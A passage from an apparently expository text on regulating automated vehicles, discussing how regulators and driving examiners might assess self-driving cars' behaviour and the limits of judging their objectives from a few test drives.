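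Legislators could regulate behaviour more easily than they could set the weights directly, because a weight has a definite meaning only inside one planner, and a neural network trained by imitation may have no such weights. The German commission wanted transparent public guidance on how to program automated vehicles, with review by an independent body. *Automated vehicles* describes how Britain's driving test agency has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. Regulators can also act after a failure, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

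An examiner can fail a car for passing a cyclist too closely without knowing the car's objective. But an examiner sees only a few drives, and as with the van, cars whose objectives are weighted very differently may behave identically in all of them. To find the difference, regulators would need scenes in which the cars choose differently, and they would have to decide in advance which choice they want.
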